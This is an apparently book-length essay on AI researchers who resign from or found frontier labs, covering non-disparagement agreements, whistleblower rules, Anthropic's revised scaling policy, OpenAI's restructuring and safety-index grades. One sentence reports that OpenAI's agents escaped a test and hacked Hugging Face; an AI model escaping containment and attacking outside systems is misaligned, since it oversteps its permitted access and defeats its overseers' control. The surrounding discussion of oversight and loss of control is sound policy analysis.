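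The economist Albert Hirschman described the choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Managers who lose enough customers or staff to a rival have a reason to improve, and they listen more carefully to complaints from people who might leave. But the people who care most about quality, and would complain most effectively, often leave first, so easy exit can weaken voice.

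Amodei argued for exit, saying that a successful competitor can change a company more than an employee who argues with the boss can. A researcher who resigns and publishes their reasons combines exit with voice but does not compete with the company.

Hirschman also noticed that people cannot fully leave an organisation that produces a public evil, because they still have to live with what it does. An AI researcher who resigns over the risk of extinction still faces that risk. He thought this could keep people in their jobs, since they believe things would get worse without them, and that this belief grows stronger as the organisation deteriorates. Founders can reason in the same way that the more dangerous the race looks, the more important it seems to keep their own lab in it.

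### What OpenAI charged for criticism

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 at 75. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. He told the New York Times that he partly regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". The labs' argument for building advanced AI themselves starts from the same claim.

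Hinton gave up less than a younger researcher would have, because he was near retirement and his reputation did not depend on his employer. His warning drew wide attention, but its effect on the labs is hard to identify. Later that month he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei also signed it and continued to build advanced AI.

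Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI since 2022, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Vox reported that the promise lasted for life and that people who signed could not say it existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that his equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. The New York Times valued the equity at roughly $1.7 million.

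OpenAI could punish a refusal by cancelling the person's equity or by barring them from the occasional sales in which staff turned equity into cash. Because OpenAI was a private company, someone barred from those sales held equity that was valuable on paper but that they could not spend.

After Vox published the terms in May 2024, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then reported that company documents with his signature contained such provisions. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from their promises not to disparage the company, except where the promise was mutual. Kokotajlo kept his equity. Anthropic's founders may still be bound, because they seem to have agreed with OpenAI that neither side would disparage the other.

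None of the other resignations has had such a clear effect. OpenAI had used specific terms for years without any sign that it meant to stop, then withdrew them days after a reporter exposed them. But the change concerned how OpenAI treated former staff, which was much easier to fix than how it built AI.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had also contained such promises, but said the company had never tied them to vested equity. He wrote that they conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and that the company was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese account of New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind, still warns that companies may make leavers choose between their vested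 equity and their freedom to criticise. The eight left in different years, so this may describe OpenAI's old terms.

### The right to warn

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked the labs to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risk, to tolerate open criticism, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked the labs not to retaliate against people who went public after those channels failed, even if they disclosed confidential information. They explained that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks they worried about involved nothing illegal.

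In September 2025, California passed SB 53, which protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to investigate that their company poses a substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

The letter was probably not the main cause of the law that followed it. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had contained whistleblower protections since February 2024, four months before the letter appeared. The governor vetoed that bill, and its author tried again with SB 53. The signatories may have helped by showing legislators that employees wanted protection.

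SB 53 protects much less than the signatories asked for. It does not cover someone who takes confidential information to a newspaper, and a researcher who works on making models more capable might not qualify for protection. People who leave also normally remain bound by confidentiality, so they can tell the public that the next model frightens them but cannot describe the test result behind that fear.

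### Taking the complaint to a competitor

Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team working on how to control superintelligence, resigned in May 2024. He complained publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a remark quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). Less than two weeks after resigning, he joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research.

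Leike criticised his old employer and, because Anthropic existed, kept his access to frontier models. Neither Hinton nor Kokotajlo could do both. Founding a careful lab therefore has a benefit that models of the AI race leave out. It lets people who object to how another company treats safety threaten to leave without ending their careers, which in Hirschman's terms strengthens their voice.

Amodei adds to the pressure by asking recruits to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies* quotes him saying in a 2024 interview that after five such explanations, "the other company gets really sick of it". Managers then learn why someone left, which exit alone does not show them. The evidence that this practice works comes mainly from Amodei, who has an interest in believing it does.

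The method also depends on Anthropic deserving its reputation. Sukheja reports that Nathan Calvin, of the AI-safety advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine things Anthropic had done over the previous year that he thought undermined its commitments. Every researcher who changes employers strengthens one competitor at another's expense, and if the new employer turns out to be racing too, the researcher has only moved from one racing company to another. Jacob Coxon reached that conclusion in 2026. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May, mainly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and resigned four months later.

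### From a letter about poetry to 100 million readers

The year's resignations began on 9 February 2026, when Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, published a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, and that he planned to study poetry. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) noted that he did not specify why he was leaving. He named no decision he objected to, so Anthropic had little it could correct in response. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, later joked that people who leave AI companies announce that they have stared into the endless night and are off to study philosophy.

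Two days after Sharma's letter, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in a New York Times essay about its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She accepted that OpenAI was promising to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers, but argued that the ad business would give it "strong incentives to override its own rules". Her complaint was specific enough for anyone to check later. Although it did not concern extinction, it described the same weakness that founders' safeguards have when they become expensive to keep.

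Tech Brew grouped both resignations with those of two co-founders who left xAI that week, although those two said amicable farewells and gave no safety reason. It also mentioned Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive whom OpenAI had dismissed in January for alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT before her dismissal, but that does not show it was the reason. Including people like these can easily inflate counts of "safety departures".

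While at DeepMind, Alex Turner objected to Google's agreement to license AI to the Pentagon. NDTV reports that he gathered support from more than 250 colleagues for a petition and sent the lab's leaders a 25-page alternative before resigning in July. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and the use of AI in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner says these commitments are not binding. He has since said that OpenAI and Anthropic should slow down on their own, but that no single lab can remove the danger and the United States and China will have to coordinate.

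Coxon's resignation reached a far larger audience. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September he wrote on X that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to 不懂经, he later told New York Magazine that he feared the models the company would train next, or at the latest the ones after those. Researchers still supplied the ideas and set the direction, but he feared they would start to lose control of the research.

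Coxon said he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He had left two months before any of his equity in the company vested, as Antonin (2026) points out in *Good people refuse to do bad things*. He told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was genuine, but that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Newsletter writer Zvi noted in *AI #195* that Coxon has also pledged to donate his equity, presumably the stake he earned at OpenAI.

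In a reply reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote that he was surprised Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had actually worked at Anthropic for about four months and in the industry for three years. Bremmer's doubt is still partly justified, because research on pretraining does not make someone an authority on human extinction. Coxon had better grounds for writing that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had worked beside them, and some of his colleagues soon confirmed what he said.

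David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the start of October after three and a half years, during which he led the drafting of its current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system, watching for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow with the systems' abilities. He wanted labs to run like airports or nuclear power plants, where several layers of protection catch a tired mechanic's mistake. As far as he knew, none of the colleagues he had met at OpenAI had worked on the safety of aeroplanes or reactors.

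Anthropic's and OpenAI's founders had both argued that people learn to make AI safe by working with real systems, so Robinson was challenging one of their main reasons for being at the frontier. Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* collects replies, including one from an OpenAI employee who posts as roon and called iterative deployment a massive success. If AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, he wrote, the company will have learned that through iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, regretted having helped to popularise the term. He thought people should learn from experience what they cannot learn any other way, but that releasing a product with known faults speeds up the release without speeding up the learning. Brundage's argument is stronger, because it keeps what is useful in deployment without justifying rushed releases.

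In a statement quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, OpenAI replied to Robinson that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". Robinson told NPR, in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), that losing control of AI worried him most, although he thought it was still some way off. Zvi, however, thinks Robinson is not very worried about extinction.

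### Speaking without leaving

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, observed that Coxon's resignation differed from earlier ones because people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger still had access to Anthropic's models and, unlike Coxon, could still speak about its current work, but readers had to take into account that Anthropic paid him.

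The nonprofit Palisade Research collected more testimony of this kind on the website frominside.ai. It had recorded 22 interviews with current and former lab employees and published 12 when SMARTmania covered the project in a Czech article, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks the chance of human extinction is about 50 per cent. Neel Nanda of DeepMind, who had signed the 2024 letter, puts it at 10 per cent or more and says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the danger. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI needs real government oversight. Mary Phuong of DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary.

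Palisade admits that its sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, safety staff are over-represented, and people with something to say were more likely to accept. Ladish is Palisade's founder. A broader survey by AI Impacts, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, asked how likely extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was. The median answer from 1,489 people was 10 per cent and the mean was 18 per cent. Nanda's estimate is therefore close to the middle of the wider field, while Irving's is far above it. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, so worried researchers may be over-represented in that survey too.

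Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* relays an Axios report in which other employees, speaking anonymously, said executives at OpenAI and Anthropic were out of touch with the dangers of unreleased models. Anonymous staff can describe what is happening now, but readers don't know who they are and can't judge their motives.

Staying also carries the risk of dismissal. Around the time Robinson left, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had worked on monitoring its models: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. On 8 October Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritising safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". In a joint letter, the three warned that abrupt dismissals like theirs were chilling the company's open culture. They also feared that OpenAI might use the case to end its work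 with independent auditors.

OpenAI says its investigation confirmed that the fired researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, and an executive told staff that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts* reports both sides' accounts. Both could be true, because a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against employees it considers troublesome. To judge the case, outsiders would need to know what the information was, who received it and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other employees, none of which is public.

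Coverage of Robinson's resignation also mentioned the dismissals. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the two, although they happened within days of each other. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* includes the earlier departure of OpenAI's safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, in the same upheaval but doesn't explain why Heidecke left.

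### What Coxon changed

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Within a week, X had counted 169 million views, including repeat views by the same person. TIME made the debate its cover story with *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026).

In the following days, employees at several labs urged their executives to pause, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Altman told OpenAI's staff that week he was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, and on 12 September Amodei publicly called for a slower pace. Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley demanded investigations and regulation, and Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

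Coxon did not cause all of this. In July OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and employees at three labs had met to discuss what to do. The dismissed researchers say that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition that month for an industry-wide slowdown. Amodei published his 3,800-word essay four days after Coxon's post, so he may have started it before the post. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, attribute the surge in public attention to both Coxon and the chief executives' statements, and nobody can separate the two effects with much confidence.

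Coxon probably affected the timing. Zvi calls what happened a preference cascade. Many people keep a view to themselves because they think it will make them look extreme. Each person who speaks and survives the ridicule makes speaking a little less risky for the next. Messages inside Anthropic fit this explanation well. One employee wrote that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying", and another that he had taken "the group chat public". Sharma's warning in February had no comparable result. Coxon was clearer about what he feared, but he also spoke after the hack, when many more of his colleagues were ready to agree.

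The public debate had produced little binding law by the time the three dismissed researchers published their letter. The White House had arranged a voluntary code of conduct, and The Straits Times judged that American regulators were unlikely to intervene. Coxon had helped change what people at the labs were willing to say, but he could not make the labs keep to what those people said.

### The exits compared

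The main routes open to a worried researcher differ as follows.

| | Found a rival | Warn the public | Join a rival | Start a nonprofit | Stay and argue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Billions from investors | None, and perhaps lost equity | New salary and equity | Millions from donors | Keeps salary and equity |
| Access to models and information | Full access to its own models | Ends on leaving | Full access at the new lab | Whatever the labs allow | Full access |
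| Effect on the race | Adds a competitor | Indirect, through staff and politics | Moves talent between competitors | Small | Depends on the person's job |
| Credibility | Has something to sell | High on motive, lower on current facts | Has a new employer to promote | Depends on donors | High on facts, lower on motive |
| Personal cost | Low if the lab succeeds | High | Low | Lower pay | Risk of dismissal |
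| Reversibility | Very hard to undo | Hard to retract | Easy | Fairly easy | Can still leave |

A researcher with a specific idea may gain freedom by leaving a large lab, even if the new organisation is tiny. Rishub Jain left DeepMind in May 2026 and helped to start Sampura Research, a nonprofit that combines human and AI reviewers to catch models misbehaving. It had raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. The total is about 1 per cent of the first $1 billion that Safe Superintelligence raised. Yet Jain expected to have more resources for his project than he had at Google, where his colleagues had lost interest in it.

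Nonprofits can also do work that labs should not do for themselves. Brundage founded AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies. An auditor does not need to train a frontier model but does need access to the labs, which a lab can withdraw unless the law requires it.

People who warn the public lose their inside knowledge quickly. Coxon was afraid of models that did not exist yet, and within a year or so he will know little more about the newest ones than an attentive outsider. Kokotajlo adapted by starting the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI largely from public evidence. Warnings can also frighten companies and governments into an arms race, as Legg feared in 2011. Someone who reads that AI will soon be able to hack anything may conclude that their own country should get it first.

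Founders have the opposite problem, because they keep their knowledge but acquire an interest in racing. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how this happens. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and resigned about three months before publishing the letter in November 2026. He thinks Anthropic's founders were sincere, but argues that employees who believe their company is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. They will then demand very strong grounds for any decision that might make it fall behind, even one that safety would otherwise favour.

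Zarkesh thinks the same belief distorts Anthropic's view of other labs. The company justifies its work at the frontier partly by saying that it does not trust anyone else to lead. That justification weakens as its competitors behave better, so its staff have an incentive to go on thinking badly of them. He says this was true of him too, and that he saw how much motivated reasoning he had been doing only after he had left and had hundreds of conversations with people outside. ITHome's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* also quotes him admitting that he had been prejudiced against Altman and urging Altman and Amodei to talk to each other more.

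Zarkesh can't show that this bias decided any particular question at Anthropic. Its founders had worked for Altman for years, so the company may have distrusted its competitors because it had good evidence about them. Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for its research and for sacrifices such as delaying its next large training run, but he still came to believe that it had significantly sped up the race. His account is useful mainly because it describes a pressure that would affect even a lab full of conscientious people, perhaps more strongly than one that only wanted money.

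Founding a lab is also much harder to reverse than resigning from one. A researcher who regrets resigning can find another job; Leike found one within two weeks. If Anthropic's founders decided that starting the company had been a mistake, they would still have investors, customers and thousands of employees, and the company could continue even if they left.

### The people who remain

Critics of resignation argue that it removes the most careful staff from labs. If everyone who worries about extinction leaves, the people who remain will make the same decisions with less argument. Hirschman's theory predicts this loss, which can be hard to see in headcount. Anthropic reported about 5,300 employees in the filing for its stock-market listing, so a few dozen resignations would barely change its size. But Robinson had overseen 12 safety reports, and his successor will not immediately know where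 the earlier ones fell short.

The objection applies less to Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, because his departure slightly reduced the labour going into the part of the race he feared. Safety staff face a harder choice, and Nanda's test is sensible for them if they can apply it honestly while enjoying the work and the salary. In September 2026, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group that wants to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She asked those who stayed to think about how to use their leverage.

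Founders who leave to start rivals also take careful people away from labs, usually in groups. When Anthropic's founders left at the end of 2020, OpenAI lost several of the senior researchers most willing to oppose Altman. Three years later, almost the entire staff sided with him against the board. The founders might not have changed that outcome even if they had stayed.

Those who leave can answer that they had already argued and lost. Some of the former employees in 不懂经's account said that their leaders listened attentively, promised to change and then did nothing. OpenAI staff got Altman back within days in 2023 because they threatened to leave for Microsoft. Managers have much less reason to listen to their most worried researchers if they know those researchers will stay whatever happens.

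## What became of the founding promises by 2026

The labs' founders offered promises as evidence that they would be careful. By 2026 several of these promises had lapsed, so employees who stayed could no longer hold managers to them. The table lists the status of each promise in 2026.

| Lab | Founding safeguard | Position in 2026 | Lab's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Ethics board over AGI; no military use | Google controls the lab; the military limit no longer applies | Influence inside Google matters more than formal structures; democracies should lead in AI |
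| OpenAI | Nonprofit in control; capped profits | Control kept, cap removed | Building AGI takes more capital than a nonprofit can raise |
| OpenAI | Stop-and-assist clause | Never publicly invoked | None |
| Anthropic | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Replaced by a pledge that depends on competitors | A lab that pauses alone may leave careless ones in front |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Kept, with new powers over outside review | No reduction to explain |
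| xAI | A "maximally curious" AI | Still no rule that outsiders could check; xAI is now part of SpaceX | Musk expects a curious AI to value humanity |
| Safe Superintelligence | No product before safe superintelligence | Still official in July 2026, but Sutskever has said it may change | Gradual release would help people prepare |

OpenAI and Anthropic have kept the bodies that can overrule their managers but loosened the limits on what investors may earn and on what the company may train. A rule against training delays a company whenever a model's capabilities outpace the safeguards, while a board has little effect on the company until it objects.

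### Google's weapons pledge and Hassabis's new role

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against work for the Pentagon, Google promised not to pursue weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". The promise covered the whole company, including DeepMind, whose founders had reportedly obtained a limit on military use in 2014. Google deleted the 2018 promise on 4 February 2025. It now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

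An outsider could check the old promise by asking whether Google had built a weapon, but checking the new one requires knowing how Google supervised a project and judging whether that supervision was appropriate. In a blog post explaining the change, Hassabis and another senior executive, James Manyika, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. This is a reasonable case for helping democratic governments defend themselves, but it also applies the founding argument to weapons, and Hassabis was now using it to remove a limit similar to one he had once asked for.

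Google's competitors Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also banned military uses and then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, according to reviewers in the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*.

Hassabis stopped running DeepMind on 5 August 2026 and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, a longtime DeepMind researcher, took over daily operations and reports to Pichai (Bonk, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*, 2026). Semafor connected the change with competition. Google still had not released a new version of Gemini, its main AI model, that it had planned for June, and prominent staff had been leaving for months. Google's shares fell 4 per cent on 5 August.

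There is no public sign that Hassabis lost an argument about safety. But some of his influence inside Google came with the job he gave up, and he had decided to rely on that influence after the talks on DeepMind's independence failed in 2021. As Alphabet's chief scientist he may have more say over the whole group, but he no longer manages the lab day to day. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether any body inside DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement, which is roughly the opposite of the "trustless" arrangement he originally wanted.

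### What OpenAI's nonprofit kept

OpenAI turned its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, after months of negotiation with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and appoints and can remove its directors. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety. These terms give the nonprofit clearer powers over safety than those OpenAI announced in 2019.

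OpenAI's nonprofit gave up its claim to all profit above the investors' caps in exchange for about a quarter of the company's shares, worth $130 billion at the time according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). The exchange leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI becomes an ordinary technology giant, because under the old terms investors could have taken nearly all the profit before reaching their caps. But if AGI creates the enormous wealth the founders expected, the nonprofit will receive less than it would have under the old terms, because investors' returns are no longer capped.

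The weakness that the 2023 board crisis exposed remained after the restructuring. The foundation's and the company's boards began with nearly the same members, so the foundation was largely supervising itself, and employees can still threaten to leave. OpenAI's leaders can also override its Safety Advisory Group, the staff who review dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers recommended ending the leaders' power to do so.

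Musk asked a court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and said they "stole a charity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). Press accounts of the damages he sought for the nonprofit range from $79 billion to $150 billion. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury in Oakland took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims on that ground.

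Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to the Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He sued in 2024, five years after OpenAI created its for-profit arm and showed him the announcement in advance. Musk answered that he understood what had happened only in 2023, and told the court that thinking someone might steal your car is different from them stealing it.

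Musk is right that neither the judge nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. He said he would appeal, and an antitrust claim remained open after the verdict. The case suggests that donors are poorly placed to enforce a lab's founding promises. OpenAI's promises concern what it will do with AGI, which may take decades to arrive, but a donor has only a few years to sue once the company starts to change. State attorneys general have more power to intervene, and they had already approved the new structure with conditions. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes the judge as very hesitant to undo their work.

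### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made the most specific of the founding promises. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in which the company said it might have "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the safety procedures they required. In 2024 it restated this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

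On 24 February 2026 the company replaced that commitment. In the new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the stricter industry-wide measures, it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

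- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

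Neither promise applies when Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, the situation its founders feared when they left OpenAI. The first promise will also rarely apply if the leading labs stay as close as they are now. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei says leading American labs are often only a few months apart. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, and Anthropic has in effect written that rule into its policy.

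One reason the company gave was that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved much harder to apply than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Some of the stronger protections may also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND has judged that protecting a model against the most capable national intelligence services is not currently possible.

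Anthropic deserves some credit for how it changed the pledge. It could have kept the pledge on paper and defined the later safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it rejected that option because doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

OpenAI and Google were already strong rivals in 2023, and the promise was valuable then because Anthropic seemed willing to keep it even when doing so would hurt its business. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an Anthropic executive's remark to TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". An Anthropic board member wrote that the new system avoided tying the company "to the mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him there because he knew he would later want to get free.

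The old pledge never forced Anthropic to stop a training run. Anthropic says the pledge pushed it to develop filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, which it put into use in May 2025 with a manageable burden. The company therefore kept the promise while it was manageable and withdrew it before it became very burdensome. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so it may not have technically broken them, but people who joined or defended the company because of the pledge had good reason to feel misled.

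Anthropic offered more openness in exchange. It now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside reviewers for the most capable ones. According to Anthropic (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power in April to request such a review and approve the reviewers. The company also publishes a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. In October it reported meeting one of them almost three months early by building an automated system to find ways around its filters for biological weapons (Anthropic, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*). That November it delayed training its next model by six weeks. Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks fit, but with the pledge gone, no rule requires it to.

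### Are labs founded over safety more careful?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of building AI depends on how developers behave, and is not like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". He gives this as part of his reason for entering the field. If he is right and the founders are unusually careful, their labs should behave differently from companies whose founders had other motives.

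The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest public comparison of the companies. The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as how a company tests for dangerous abilities and how it treats whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then give each company a letter grade in the areas they know best. They judge companies against a fixed standard rather than against one another, and decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the grades into numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averages them. The July 2026 edition uses evidence up to 3 June.

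| Company | Founded partly over safety | Score | Overall grade | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C | C− | D |
| Meta | No | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | No | 0.88 | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | Yes | 0.65 | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F | F | F |
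| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The four labs founded partly over safety average 1.90, and the other five average 0.77. Safe Superintelligence is missing because it has released nothing. The three leaders have a lot of money and staff to spend on safety documents, but that cannot fully explain their lead, since the Meta and Alibaba labs also belong to very rich companies.

xAI fits badly. Its founder talked about human extinction for years before he started it, yet it scored about half as much as Meta. It fell from fourth place to seventh in half a year and did not answer the institute's survey, and the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Without a rule or board of the kind other founders had offered, there was little to hold the company to once it was competing. A founder's fear of AI evidently does not produce a careful company by itself.

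Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth also weakens the link between a company's founding motives and its ranking. Meta published a fuller safety framework (a plan for handling severe risks) as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached, and other companies published or updated theirs. Laws may lead companies that weren't founded over safety to do some of what Anthropic did voluntarily.

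The index depends mainly on what companies publish, and its staff cannot verify official reports. A lab could therefore score better or worse than its safety work deserves, depending on how much it discloses and how well it writes. The institute is also an advocate that called for a pause in 2023, though the F it gave xAI suggests it does not favour Musk, who once helped to fund it.

The grades follow particular promises only loosely. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), to B− after the company had dropped its pledge to pause, even though the reviewers told it to reverse that decision. They presumably gave more weight to the framework's added detail and plans for outside audits.

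SaferAI, a research nonprofit, rates only the frameworks themselves. It gives each company a percentage based on how it identifies risks, whether it sets measurable thresholds, what protections it applies and who is responsible for them. In July 2025, Anthropic scored 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. Anthropic and OpenAI again ranked highest, but this time DeepMind ranked below Meta. These scores predate Anthropic's rewrite, and SaferAI has since updated its ratings. The agreement between the two ratings is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Future of Life Institute's panel does its own grading but uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence.

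In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because it was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have agreed. But reports linked Anthropic's technology to an American strike that reportedly killed about 120 children. When journalists asked about the strike, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

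On this evidence, Anthropic is more careful than most of its competitors, and OpenAI and DeepMind are probably more careful than Meta or DeepSeek. That supports the founders' claim, which was only that they would be more careful than others. The evidence is less reassuring about the outcome, because the best grade for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people, was a D+.

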